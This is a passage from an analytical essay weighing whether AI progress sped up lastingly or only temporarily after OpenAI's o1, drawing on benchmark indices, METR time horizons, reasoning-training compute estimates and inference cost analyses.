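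The dependence argument still leaves o1 unexplained. A model that crosses three thresholds in one day may be an ordinary model that met three thresholds close together, or it may have gained an unusual amount of ability. The binomial calculation cannot distinguish these cases, because a jump in ability would also make crossings arrive together. The size of the step is the useful measure. On Epoch AI's index, o1 scores ten points above Gemini 1.5 Pro, the best model before September 2024, which is about 20 months of progress at six points a year.

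### Whether the indices share a measurement artefact

This reply relies on the index, and some critics doubt that the index can support it. They argue that benchmark authors respond to the models they have, so the benchmarks changed at the same time as the models. If so, the ECI and METR's time horizon may not independently confirm each other, even though both appear to speed up in 2024.

On the ECI, the problem would come from the mix of tests. Many new benchmarks have appeared since 2024, with an emphasis on mathematics, coding and multi-step problems, the same skills that reasoning training develops. Adding many tests of one kind tilts the index's single axis towards that skill, so the scores of models that are good at it rise faster than their general ability. If this happened, newer tests should separate strong models from weak ones more sharply than older tests do. On average they do,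 with slopes about 1.5 times as steep for benchmarks released since the start of 2024 as for earlier ones. This is suggestive but not conclusive, since newer tests could have steeper slopes for other reasons.

METR's task suite similarly joins short software tasks with much longer ones. A long task is roughly a chain of short steps that must all succeed. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a 20-step task 36% of the time, and raising the per-step rate to 98% brings that to 67%. The same improvement adds only three points on a single-step task. Steady gains per step would therefore look like an acceleration once models had finished the short tasks and begun to make progress on the long ones. METR's raw scores start to climb faster at about a quarter of the total, which is roughly the point where models have finished the short tasks.

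METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), partly tested whether the short tasks distort the trend. It found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 on tasks outside the short set came within 11% of that rate. The short tasks therefore do not seem to distort the long-run trend much. Growth so close to the earlier rate also offers little support for an acceleration, although METR published the paper in March 2025, when few reasoning models existed.

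*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* compared nine recent benchmarks that AI companies report in their announcements with ten that they do not. Models scored only 0.12 capability units higher on the reported tests, equal to about two and a half months of frontier progress, and the difference was not statistically significant. This counts against the idea that companies lifted the ECI by training for particular tests. It is weaker evidence against a tilted axis, because the comparison averages over all models and does not test whether the gap widened when reasoning models arrived. WeirdML, a single test that does not depend on joining benchmarks together, shows no acceleration, as the critics would expect.

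Fitted trends can also bend by chance. When the same paper simulated progress at a constant rate, its detector still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average (14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the record). A bend in one index is therefore only moderate evidence that the underlying pace changed.

The artefact argument can weaken the index's evidence on how fast ability rose and how far apart the thresholds were, but it cannot explain the crossings themselves, which compare a model with people on a fixed test. Steady progress explains the cluster only if the thresholds lie close together in true ability, and no measure free of the same problem has shown that they do.

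### How fixing common failures gives a steady exponential

Progress can be steady even though research depends on irregular discoveries. Suppose that an AI system has many kinds of failure, each 10% rarer than the one before, and that developers fix the most common kinds first because those fixes help most. If each release removes the seven most common kinds that remain, the total failure rate falls to 0.9⁷, or 48%, of its previous level with each release.

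On long tasks, halving an agent's failure rate roughly doubles its time horizon. An agent that fails 2% of steps has an even chance of finishing a task of about 34 steps, while one that fails 1% has an even chance of finishing about 69. If each release halves the failure rate, regular releases produce steady exponential growth in the time horizon without any breakthroughs. Developers fix the failures that matter only on long tasks last, because those failures are rare.

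Under this mechanism, the pace could also change. A method that let developers fix 14 kinds of failure per release would quadruple the time horizon each time. Reasoning training might be such a method, since it gives developers a systematic way to attack any failure that a program can detect. Progress would then speed up where answers are easy to check and stay at its old rate elsewhere. The model makes a straight-line trend the natural expectation, but it doesn't imply that the trend must continue.

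### Smooth trends made of successive methods

Some people who expect steady progress accept that reasoning training caused o1's results. They see a long trend as a series of methods, each of which brings rapid gains that then level off, and reasoning training as the latest of these. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the airspeed record as an example. Propellers, turbojets and later engines each improved until they reached their physical limits, and then a better technology replaced them.

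Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, put this idea into an equation. They treat a model's time horizon as the product of a base-model part and a reasoning part, each following its own S-curve over time. Because the parts multiply, faster growth in one can offset slower growth in the other. As an invented example, suppose that better base models multiply the time horizon by 3, 3, 1.5 and 1 in four successive periods, while reasoning multiplies it by 1, 1, 2 and 3. The total triples in every period. Someone who saw only the total would see steady exponential growth and no sign that its source had changed.

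Ge and colleagues fitted their equation to 15 record-setting models. In their fit, base-model progress was fastest in November 2024, and reasoning progress would be fastest in June 2026. They concluded that growth would level off without another breakthrough, but Astral Codex Ten reports that the next model to appear broke the forecast. That failure is stronger evidence against the predicted plateau than against the idea of overlapping methods, because the equation has no term for a third method or for a reasoning curve that keeps rising. The data are also too limited to identify the right curve. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a forum post, fitted four growth curves to METR's results. All four matched past results about equally well but gave very different forecasts.

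It is harder for this view to explain why successive methods should add up to a straight line. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* lists modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer (the design behind current language models) in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022 and chain of thought in 2024. It argues that companies have little reason to bet on a new approach while more computing power still improves the old one. When the old one stops improving, they try the ideas they already have, and progress resumes "wherever LLMs stop working, going at the same rate". This explains why a new method might arrive when needed, but not why its gains should be the right size to continue the trend. An unusually good method would push progress above it.

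This version makes a claim about what would have happened without reasoning training, which nobody can observe, but it has a testable consequence. If reasoning training only replaced a slowing method, the frontier should have continued to advance at about its earlier rate. On the ECI, it has advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024, more than twice the rate Epoch AI gives for models without reasoning training. Defenders of steady progress have to attribute most of that difference to the index rather than to faster progress.

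## The case for a one-time jump

People who think the cluster came from a one-time jump accept that progress sped up after September 2024, but they expect the faster pace to end. Reasoning training used very little compute at first, so developers could multiply it by ten every few months while barely raising their total training compute. Once reasoning training uses as much compute as pretraining, developers can multiply it only by also multiplying total training compute, which has been growing about fourfold a year for the largest training runs.

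If this is right, o1 and o3 arrived during a short period of unusually easy gains. The trend would be steep for a year or two, then return to its old slope at a higher level. It would look like a slope change if measured during the steep part and like a level shift if measured years later. The argument depends on how small the starting budget was and how much each increase improved ability.

### How small the starting budget was

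In May 2025, Josh You collected the public evidence in an essay for Epoch AI. The tenfold increase from o1 to o3 also appeared on an OpenAI chart of AIME scores against training compute, but the presenters did not explain the compute axis. The essay takes the axis to mean reasoning training alone, because the earliest version of o1 on the chart scored around 25% with a ten-thousandth of o3's compute. A model with that little total training compute would probably fail almost every AIME problem. OpenAI released o3 only four months after o1.

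The chart gave no absolute amounts, so the essay used estimates for DeepSeek-R1, whose scores were close to o1's. In Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1*, Ege Erdil had estimated that the reasoning training ran for 8,000 steps, each with 1,024 problems and 64 attempts per problem. At an average of 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per attempt, that makes about 2 trillion tokens. Each token took about eight arithmetic operations for each of the 37 billion weights in use, for a total of about 6 × 10²³ operations, or roughly $1 million of computing. Pretraining had taken about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, so the reasoning stage used about 20% as many. Erdil had guessed the number of problems per step from DeepSeek's earlier work, and warned that half as many would halve the estimate.

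DeepSeek later reported in *DeepSeek-R1* that it trained R1-Zero on 512 GPUs for about 198 hours and R1 for about 80 more, and spent 5,000 GPU-hours preparing data. The total, about 147,000 GPU-hours, would cost $294,000 at the $2 an hour that Erdil assumed, which matches the cost reported in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Pretraining had taken about 2.66 million GPU-hours, so R1-Zero's training took less than 4% as many. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) gives 3.75%. The 20% estimate was about five times too high.

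The correction lowers the base and somewhat strengthens the argument, since DeepSeek could have multiplied its reasoning compute by more than 25 before it matched its pretraining compute. It is weaker evidence about OpenAI, because nobody outside the company knows o1's reasoning compute, and Josh You noted that o1 was probably a larger model than R1. His essay also left out the cost of failed experiments, which may far exceed that of the final run.

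The forecast follows from the gap between these amounts and the largest training runs, which used over 10²⁶ operations. Reasoning training had to grow about 170-fold from 6 × 10²³ to reach that level, and the largest runs were growing fourfold a year. If reasoning compute kept growing tenfold every three to five months, it would catch up in 8 to 15 months. The essay gives the date as "by 2026". Replacing the 20% estimate with DeepSeek's real hours delays this by only three or four months, because growth that fast soon makes up for even a fivefold error in the starting point.

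Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had described the same situation in January 2025 in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He wrote that every company was still spending little on the reinforcement learning stage, and that raising spending from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains. He called this a "crossover point", at which a new method is early on its curve and several companies can build good reasoning models. He expected it to pass quickly, because companies were already working to raise this spending to hundreds of millions and billions of dollars. Going from $1 million to $100 million takes two tenfold increases, or about eight months at the pace of o1 to o3.

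Amodei knew Anthropic's spending, so his remark is good evidence that the base was small. It is weaker evidence for a later slowdown, because he was explaining how a Chinese company with fewer chips could match o1 and predicting an end to easy imitation. In the same essay, he forecast AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything, most likely in 2026 or 2027.

### What each tenfold increase costs

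Let *r* be the compute for reasoning training divided by the compute for pretraining. A tenfold increase in reasoning training multiplies total training compute by (1 + 10*r*) / (1 + *r*), so the size of the increase depends on the developer's initial value of *r*.

| Reasoning compute relative to pretraining | Total before | Total after a tenfold increase | Total cost multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
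| 1% | 1.01 | 1.10 | 1.09 |
| 4%, about the share for R1-Zero | 1.04 | 1.40 | 1.35 |
| 10% | 1.10 | 2.00 | 1.8 |
| 100% | 2.00 | 11.00 | 5.5 |
| 1,000% | 11.00 | 101.00 | 9.2 |

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), Toby Ord of the University of Oxford supposes that reinforcement learning added 1% to the cost of training o1's base model. The tenfold increase in reinforcement learning from o1 to o3 would then have raised the total training cost by 9%. Once reinforcement learning costs as much as training the base model, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, and each later one multiplies it by nearly ten.

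At least one company, xAI, seems to have reached parity in the summer of 2025. A chart in its launch video for Grok 4 showed reasoning training using as much compute as pretraining. In November 2025, Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached parity but were probably close. A company at parity has little room to shift more compute, since moving its entire pretraining budget into reasoning training would only double the reasoning budget.

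Slowing from tenfold growth every four months to fourfold growth a year would cut the number of tenfold increases in reasoning compute from three a year to 0.6. If scores rise by a fixed amount with each tenfold increase, as OpenAI's charts suggest, gains from adding reasoning compute would come about a fifth as fast. Pretraining and better algorithms would still contribute, so overall progress would slow by less. Josh You raised the possibility that data and algorithms had driven most of the gains in reasoning models, in which case progress could stay fast after compute growth slowed.

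### Ord's reading of the o1 and o3 charts

Ord also argues that reasoning training was always a poor use of compute, and that this was hidden only because it started from so little compute. OpenAI's announcement of o1 charted accuracy on AIME against both reasoning-training compute and inference compute. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in training compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%.

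The training line is thus about half as steep on a logarithmic axis. Going from 20% to 80% takes 100 times as much inference compute, or 10,000 times as much training compute. The chart from the o3 launch supports a similar slope for training, with accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in compute.

The figure of 10,000 is rounded. The o1 chart gives 16.5 points per step, so a 60-point gain would take 3.6 steps, or a factor of about 4,000. The o3 chart gives 15.5 points per step and a factor of about 7,000. Both factors are far above 100, so the rounding doesn't affect Ord's conclusion.

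Ten times as much reasoning training has about the same effect as three times as much inference compute. This fits OpenAI's charts, in which o3 matched o1's scores with about a third of the computation per answer. GPT-5 matched o3 on GPQA Diamond and SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, with about a third of the tokens. Ord takes this as a sign that GPT-5 had ten times as much reasoning training as o3. OpenAI has not published that ratio, so the GPT-5 comparison cannot confirm the rule.

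Ord attributes the poor returns to how little information reinforcement learning extracts from each attempt. A long chain of thought gets a single grade at the end, whereas pretraining gives feedback on every token. He estimates that reinforcement learning receives less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of compute. However, a constant inefficiency would only shift the line sideways on a logarithmic compute axis, without changing its slope.

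Answers can get longer during training, as R1-Zero's did, which could account for part of the shallow slope. If length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, total compute grows with the square of that number, so 100 times the compute allows only ten times as many steps. Developers can weaken this effect by capping answer length, which suggests that the slope is not a fixed property of the method.

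Two earlier studies estimated that 100 times more training compute, about the increase between successive GPT models up to GPT-4, brings the same gain as 1,000 times more inference compute. Ord estimates that reasoning training needs twice as many tenfold increases in compute as inference does for the same gain, so matching the gain from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a millionfold increase in reasoning training. Grok 4 used 200,000 GPUs, and Ord calculates that a millionfold increase would mean replacing each of them with five data centres of 200,000 GPUs. He also estimates that the industry has already had one millionfold increase, which at most doubled the total training cost. He considers it unrepeatable because a second would cost a million times the total.

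### How little the slopes rest on

The slopes come from one company, one kind of test and a few data points. OpenAI removed the absolute compute figures from its charts, and Ord knew of no OpenAI training curves for any benchmark other than AIME. The o1 and o3 charts use different versions of that exam. AIME scores can't exceed 100%, so a straight line through the middle of the range is probably part of an S-curve, as Ord acknowledges. Scores on a different test might rise faster or slower in that range.

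Ord's inference slope has wider support, since Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and several OpenAI models on ARC-AGI-1 also went from about 20% to 80% with 100 times the compute. For the training slope, he takes the similar performance of other companies' models as a sign that none of them scales much better than OpenAI's. This argument is reasonable but indirect, because a company could reach the same scores with better data and less compute.

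Khatri and colleagues ran the first large public experiment on this question, with more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total. They measured how often a model solved held-out mathematics problems as reasoning training continued, and fitted this curve:

success rate = *R* + (*A* − *R*) / (1 + (*M*/*C*)^*B*)

Here *C* is the compute used so far, *R* is the starting success rate and *A* is the ceiling. *M* is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and *B* sets the steepness. If *R* is 20%, *B* is 1 and *A* is 61% (the value for their best recipe), the success rate is 40.5% at *M*, 57.3% at ten times *M* and 60.6% at a hundred times *M*. The first tenfold increase adds 17 points and the second adds 3.

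This is close to what a one-time jump requires, but the curve applies to a fixed model and fixed training data. In the same experiments, changing the precision of some calculations raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%, and a larger model had a higher ceiling than a small one. After such improvements, developers can make further gains on a new curve. The predictions were also accurate only over short extrapolations. The researchers fitted one model's curve up to 50,000 GPU-hours and extended it to 100,000, and fitted another's up to 16,000 and extended it to 45,000. Those are twofold and nearly threefold increases, far smaller than the tenfold steps in the argument about o1 and o3.

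Reasoning training may mostly teach a model to use what it already knows, which would put a ceiling on the gains. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained a base model from Alibaba's Qwen family on 48,000 mathematics problems and compared its solutions before and after. On 240 questions, with 16 answers to each, the average number of distinct approaches per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. In their theory, training makes some of the base model's strategies more common and others rarer, without adding new ones. Gains would then stop once the model reliably picked its best strategy.

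The evidence for this is mixed. About one in eight of the trained model's answers used an approach that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question, although a larger sample might have included it. Cheng and colleagues also measured the share of problems that a model solved at least once in 1,024 attempts. After training, this share usually fell in mathematics, as their theory would allow. On a planning task called BoxNet, which the base model rarely solved, it rose from 34% to 51%. Their theory can also explain that rise if training made a rare but valid strategy common. The models were small and the training runs short, so the results show how the gain could run out, but not that it has done so at the frontier.

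### Forecasts with dates

The writer gwern raised the idea of a one-time gain within weeks of the o3 preview, in a January 2025 forum comment that Willison (2025) quoted in part. Until models showed large gains on tasks unlike their training problems, gwern wrote, o1-style training might still turn out to be like the human-feedback training behind chatbots. It would lift benchmark scores once, surprising everyone, and then ordinary scaling would resume. This was an aside in a more optimistic comment. In the passage Willison quoted, gwern argued that every problem o1 solves becomes training data for its successor, so the gains could compound.

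*Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a 2025 forum post, compared two extensions of METR's trend. If time horizons kept doubling every four months, the rate since 2024, month-long tasks would be within reach by the end of 2027. At the older seven-month rate, that would take until the end of 2029. A commenter replied that reasoning training catching up with pretraining was a plausible cause of the faster rate. If the catching-up stopped soon, it would only move the older trend forward by less than a year.

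*METR time horizons now 10x year*, another forum post, made a bolder version of the argument in early 2026. Its author expected growth to slow during 2026 and return fully to seven-month doublings in 2027, by which time the fast period would have brought forward about two years of ordinary progress.

The two estimates differ mostly in the dates they imply. If the time horizon doubles every *f* months instead of every seven, a fast period of *T* months creates a lead of *T* × (7/*f* − 1) months. Doubling every four months from September 2024 to the end of 2025 gives a lead of just under a year. The 2026 post covers all of 2024 and 2025 and uses a doubling time of 3.5 months, which gives exactly two years. But the first eight months of that period came before o1-preview, so reasoning models cannot explain the whole lead.

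| Forecast | Made | When growth slows | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Josh You, for Epoch AI | May 2025 | By 2026, when reasoning compute catches up | Reasoning compute grows about fourfold a year, and progress may slow |
| Reply to *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* | 2025 | Soon, if the catching-up ends; compute growth may also slow after 2027 | A time horizon above one month, at 50% reliability, in 2030–2032 |
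| Ord | November 2025 | After one or two more jumps beyond GPT-5 | Cheap scaling of reasoning training ends |
| *METR time horizons now 10x year* | Early 2026 | During 2026 and 2027 | The time horizon doubles every seven months |

The last forecast is the easiest to test. If the time horizon doubles every seven months, it grows about 3.3-fold in a year, compared with eightfold if it doubles every four months and nearly elevenfold if it doubles every 3.5. Even with noisy measurements, a full year of data should distinguish the seven-month rate from the faster two. Ord's forecast is harder to test, because it depends on reasoning-training budgets that companies keep secret. Josh You's essay makes a firm claim about compute and only a tentative one about capability, so fast progress in 2026 would not refute its main forecast.

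A trend that includes 2025 cannot show whether the faster growth is temporary or lasting, because everyone in this debate expects fast growth in that year. In 2026, Epoch AI found a jump and a steeper slope, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as others. A temporary period of fast growth would also produce this pattern while it lasted.

The gain may also return with each new base model. In *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* (2026), Nesov described OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as early in its reasoning training and expected later versions with the same pretraining to become considerably stronger within months. A company that releases a larger base model can start again with a modest amount of reasoning training and add to it over several releases. Progress would then come in bursts, each costing more than the last because the later stages of reasoning training would have to match a larger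 pretraining budget.

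## The case for a lasting change of pace

People who expect the faster pace to last accept that companies can't keep multiplying reasoning compute by ten every few months. But they argue that reasoning training gave developers a second way to improve models, alongside pretraining, and that its gains don't come only from compute. Developers can also apply it to stronger base models, use training data written by earlier models, find new kinds of tasks whose results can be checked, and improve the method itself. They therefore think the faster pace that began in late 2024 could continue after reasoning compute catches up with pretraining compute.

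### Sources of further gains

A stronger base model can learn more from reasoning training, because it sometimes solves problems that a weaker model almost never does. Microsoft used eight attempts per problem for Phi-4-reasoning. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a hard problem on each attempt, it has only an 8% chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts. If a better base model raises the chance per attempt to 10%, the chance of at least one success rises to 57%, and the model starts to learn from many problems that used to waste computation.

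Comparisons of finished models support the same conclusion. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, MIRI, an institute that works on AI risk, reports that models trained with more compute scored higher at every inference budget. Larger models also gained more from each extra token on harder and longer tasks. Making up for a tenfold cut in training compute took about 25 times as much inference compute. These comparisons use total training compute, so they don't isolate what a better base model adds to reasoning training.

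The outputs of one reasoning model can help train the next. Once a checker has confirmed an answer, the chain of thought behind it can serve as a worked example. Epoch AI pointed out in an early-2025 essay on reasoning models that developers can use such examples to train models of any type. It gave xAI's Grok 3, whose non-reasoning version did well on the 2025 AIME, as a probable case. Small models can also learn from these examples, as Phi-4-reasoning did from o3-mini's, and then generate the next batch at lower cost.

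The strength of this loop depends on how companies divide their compute. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord asked whether they would use the extra inference compute to answer users or to train their next models. Epoch AI's essay predicted no large shift towards internal use, because earlier methods with similar trade-offs had favoured a roughly even split. The loop is also limited to problems that some model already solves occasionally, because it supplies worked examples only for those. It therefore makes rare successes reliable and leaves the hardest problems for a later round.

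Developers can also widen the range of checkable tasks. Epoch AI's essay says that the pretraining text must contain much of the knowledge a task requires, and that a program or a reliable model must be able to judge the result easily. A contest problem meets both conditions. So does a bug fix in a large software project, because the project's own tests show whether it works. A job that takes a programmer several days could too, if someone writes good tests for it. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord, describes much of the work since o1 and o3 as an effort to extend reinforcement learning beyond mathematics and coding.

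Learning from long tasks takes a lot of compute, however. A 400,000-token attempt uses about 100 times as much as one of the 4,000-token attempts that Erdil assumed for DeepSeek-R1, and in the simplest version of the method it still gets only one grade, at the end. Moving to longer tasks therefore uses up some of the compute that better methods save.

Those savings could continue even if companies stopped increasing their spending. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a forum post, calculates that better algorithms and hardware together still multiply effective compute tenfold every 1.6 years. That is far slower than in early reasoning training, when compute grew tenfold every three to five months, so the argument supports continued progress better than progress at the pace of 2025.

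Epoch AI's reply gives a more specific reason to expect better methods. Ord's 10,000-fold figure for reasoning training comes from OpenAI's charts of o1 and o3, and OpenAI had little reason to make that stage efficient while it still used so little compute. In the experiments by Khatri and colleagues, their improved recipe gained more than twice as much from each tenfold increase in compute as GRPO, DeepSeek's algorithm. Doubling that gain halves the number of tenfold increases needed, which would turn Ord's 10,000 into 100. The experiments show that the gain depends heavily on the algorithm, but they used much less compute than o1 or o3, so the ratio may not hold for OpenAI's models.

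Slower compute growth could still slow progress in methods, because many new algorithms pay off only at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which a design that activates only part of the model for each token is 1.1 times as efficient as a standard one in a training run of 10²⁰ operations, and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. Davidson was writing about AI that improves itself through software alone. He thought this effect would probably be small, based on a guess about how companies measure algorithmic progress, and asked them to publish the data that would settle the question.

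### The falling price of a given ability

Ord also argues that reasoning training helps mostly by letting models make good use of longer answers, which add to the cost of every use. Epoch AI largely agrees with this description but disagrees about how long the added cost will last.

Its main example is FrontierMath. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach roughly 27% on the benchmark. In December, GPT-5.2 on its low reasoning setting needed about 5 million. The token count fell almost ninefold, but GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell about threefold. A threefold fall in eight months is about fivefold a year, the bottom of the five- to tenfold range that Epoch AI gives as a very rough general trend. Within that range, a job that an AI system first does for $50,000 would cost $5,000 to $10,000 a year later and $500 to $2,000 after two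 years.

The price is falling partly because chips and the software that runs models are improving. Developers also train small models to imitate the chains of thought of larger ones, and train models to reason more briefly, as Anthropic did between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4. Epoch AI warns that the trend may slow, because a model below some size may be too small to work as a general agent however well it imitates a larger one. Models trained by imitation also tend to do better on benchmarks than elsewhere, which would make the price seem to fall faster than it does.

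A lower price for last year's abilities weakens the idea that costs to users will stop progress, and cheaper chains of thought give developers more training data for the same money. The lower price doesn't by itself make the frontier advance faster.

### Cost per hour of human work

Rising costs at the frontier would still be a problem for the view that the change of pace will last. If companies had lengthened METR's time horizon by spending ever more on each hour's worth of work, the trend would eventually be limited by the cost of hiring a person. In December 2025, Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* checked for this by dividing a model's cost on a task at its time horizon by the hours a person would need for that task.

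Ord's data came from a METR chart of how each model's time horizon grows with its budget. Every curve eventually flattens, and the hourly cost is much higher near the flat part. Grok 4 cost $0.40 an hour at its cheapest point and $13 an hour where the final plateau began. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks. At its full time horizon of an hour and a half, o3 cost $350 an hour, compared with $120 for a human software engineer. Models with longer time horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs, which Ord called moderate evidence that these costs were rising exponentially. He added that the chart covered few models and that METR had estimated OpenAI's costs from o1's prices, so the OpenAI figures could be several times too high.

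Greenblatt (2026), of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* that inference costs can rise harmlessly because models are doing larger tasks. Suppose one model does a task that takes a person two hours for $6, and its successor does a four-hour task for $12. The cost has doubled, but it is still $3 per hour of human work, and the next doubling is just as affordable. Costs approach a ceiling only when they rise as a share of what a person would charge. Greenblatt suspected that progress in 2025 had mostly kept this share constant, with the gold medals at the IMO as a likely exception. His charts used invented data.

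Redwood Research later tested the idea on METR's records. For each model, it took the completed tasks that were close in length to the model's 50% time horizon. It estimated the cost of each attempt from the number of tokens and their list price, then divided by the human cost in METR's data. The estimates for recent frontier models were roughly 3% of human cost, and this share had not risen from one model to the next. Longer completed tasks did not cost a larger share either.

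Redwood Research also calculated how fast the time horizon would have grown if users had refused to pay more than a fixed share of human cost. A task counted only if the model had at least a 50% chance of completing it under the cap. The caps ranged from 1/4 to 1/32 of human cost. Since the start of 2024, the time horizon doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months with or without a cap. If heavier spending had driven the trend, the tightest cap should have slowed it noticeably. However, the tight caps exclude some models, so the trend line is fitted to fewer points.

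The hourly costs in the two analyses differ by a factor of 9 to 64, depending on the model. GPT-5 completed tasks of one to two hours at a median cost of $1.29, but under Ord's method it needed a budget of more than $10 per task to reach a time horizon in that range. METR fits the time horizon to results on tasks of many lengths, so expensive successes on four-hour tasks raise it. Ord's method includes the cost of those long tasks but divides by the shorter time horizon, which inflates the hourly figure.

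Redwood Research's figures probably err in the other direction, understating the cost, because they cover only successful attempts and models tend to succeed on the tasks that need the least work. Including failed attempts raised the cost for o1-preview, o1 and o3, but costs still showed no upward trend across models. The costs are also approximate because input and output tokens have different prices and METR's records give only a total token count. These errors matter more for the 3% figure than for the flat trend.

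The flat trend removes one reason to expect a slowdown. It doesn't affect Josh You's argument, which is about the compute companies use to train models rather than to run them.

### Ord's answers

Replying in the comments on Greenblatt's post in February 2026, Ord agreed that models use small budgets efficiently, and thought they did so even more efficiently than Greenblatt had supposed. On some curves, the time horizon seemed to grow as the fifth power of compute, so doubling the budget would multiply the task length by 32. But he had expected extra reasoning training to make a model better at every budget, and METR's curves did not show this. Apart from o1-preview, which was worse throughout, OpenAI's reasoning models were each cheaper than the others at some task lengths and more expensive at others. Ord also noted that the best hourly rate can rise from one model to the next even when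 the newer model is better at every budget.

Greenblatt answered that METR's curves show how agents perform when they are stopped early, and that an agent told to work cheaply might do much better. GPT-5, for instance, often leaves part of a task until its budget has nearly run out, so it looks weak at small budgets. Ord accepted this. The crossing curves are therefore poor evidence against reasoning training until METR measures agents that are trying to save money.

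In an online question-and-answer session that month, Tremlett and Ord's *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), he did not rule out a lasting change, because new ways of using compute might keep appearing as the old ones run out. Since nobody knows whether they will appear in time, he expects added compute to contribute about half as much to AI progress as it has since 2020.

One participant asked whether a straight-line trend through the end of 2026 would show that a new S-curve had begun. Ord expected only a little slowing in 2026. He thought reasoning compute could still grow about tenfold before it matched pretraining, and tenfold again after that, because OpenAI had already paid for a pretraining run of that size for GPT-4.5. He also thought METR's trend might keep rising partly because of heavier spending on inference. He expected appreciable slowing from 2027.

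### Work that a program can't check

Those who argue that the change of pace will last concede that the gains are largest where a machine can check the answer. Epoch AI's essay gives video editing as an example of a harder case. Instructions for the software are easy to find online, but the judgement behind a good edit is hardly written down anywhere, and training a model by trial and error would mean paying skilled people to assess individual choices. Trial and error is also difficult with robot arms, because each attempt can take minutes. The essay gave a 3 in 5 chance that by the end of 2027 an AI system would be better than top mathematicians at proving arbitrary theorems. It predicted that agents that reliably operate ordinary software would arrive much later than strong reasoning models.

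In their thread, Tremlett and Ord apply the same point to interpreting benchmarks. Companies use reasoning training on abilities they care about and can check, so benchmark scores have become a worse guide to everything else than they were before o1.

Models are still improving in areas where answers are hard to verify. Pathways AI's 2026 newsletter *Coasean Economics of Agent Swarms* cites OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as an example of weaker performance in these areas. The model scored 60% on HealthBench Professional, a test of clinical diagnosis, but that was still 15% higher than GPT-5. One score isn't enough to tell whether medicine is improving more slowly than mathematics. If it is, the faster pace applies to mathematics, coding and whatever else developers learn to check, and progress elsewhere may be closer to its old pace.

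### Predictions for 2025 and 2026

At the start of 2025, Erdil predicted that progress would accelerate that year, because DeepSeek had achieved so much with so little reasoning compute. A bolder version of the forecast was that METR's time horizon would reach eight hours by August 2025. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, reported that this had not happened. The time horizon was doubling about every 135 days, compared with 210 historically, and neither more reasoning training nor larger models had produced a very large jump. The faster doubling fits Erdil's prediction.

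The lasting view and the one-time view predict different growth only after 2025. The table shows growth since the start of 2025, assuming that the time horizon doubles every four months during the fast period and every seven months once a one-time gain has run out.

| Scenario | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting change | 8-fold | 64-fold | 512-fold |
| One-time gain, over by the start of 2026 | 8-fold | 26-fold | 86-fold |
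| One-time gain, over by the start of 2027 | 8-fold | 64-fold | 210-fold |

Fast growth throughout 2026 would therefore be evidence against an early end to the gains, but Ord's timing can't be tested until 2027. Cost gives an earlier test. If the change of pace is lasting, AI cost as a share of human cost, which Redwood Research measured, should stay roughly flat as the time horizon grows. If the share climbs well above 3%, some of that growth came from heavier spending, as Ord suspects.

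## How much reasoning training adds to the same base model

The forecasts for 2026 and 2027 assume that reasoning training produced much of the gain in late 2024. If so, a model with this training should do far better than an otherwise similar model without it. The fairest comparison uses the same base model for both, so that differences in size or pretraining text can't explain the result.

Companies seldom disclose which base model they started from, so outsiders have to infer it. AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* describes two clues. If a reasoning model and a base model have different knowledge cutoffs, the reasoning model is very unlikely to have been trained from that base, and models with similar prices are probably similar in size. Most analysts treat GPT-4o as the base of o1. The base of o3 is less certain, because it may be the newer GPT-4.1.

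### Compute-equivalent gain

In a 2025 essay, Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI estimated the compute-equivalent gain from reasoning training, meaning how much more pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1's scores.

The estimate starts with an S-curve fitted to the pretraining compute and benchmark scores of one family of models, such as OpenAI's GPT series. The curve predicts a score from compute, so reading it in reverse at the reasoning model's score gives the compute a model without reasoning training should need to reach that score. The estimate is that figure divided by the compute the non-reasoning model actually used.

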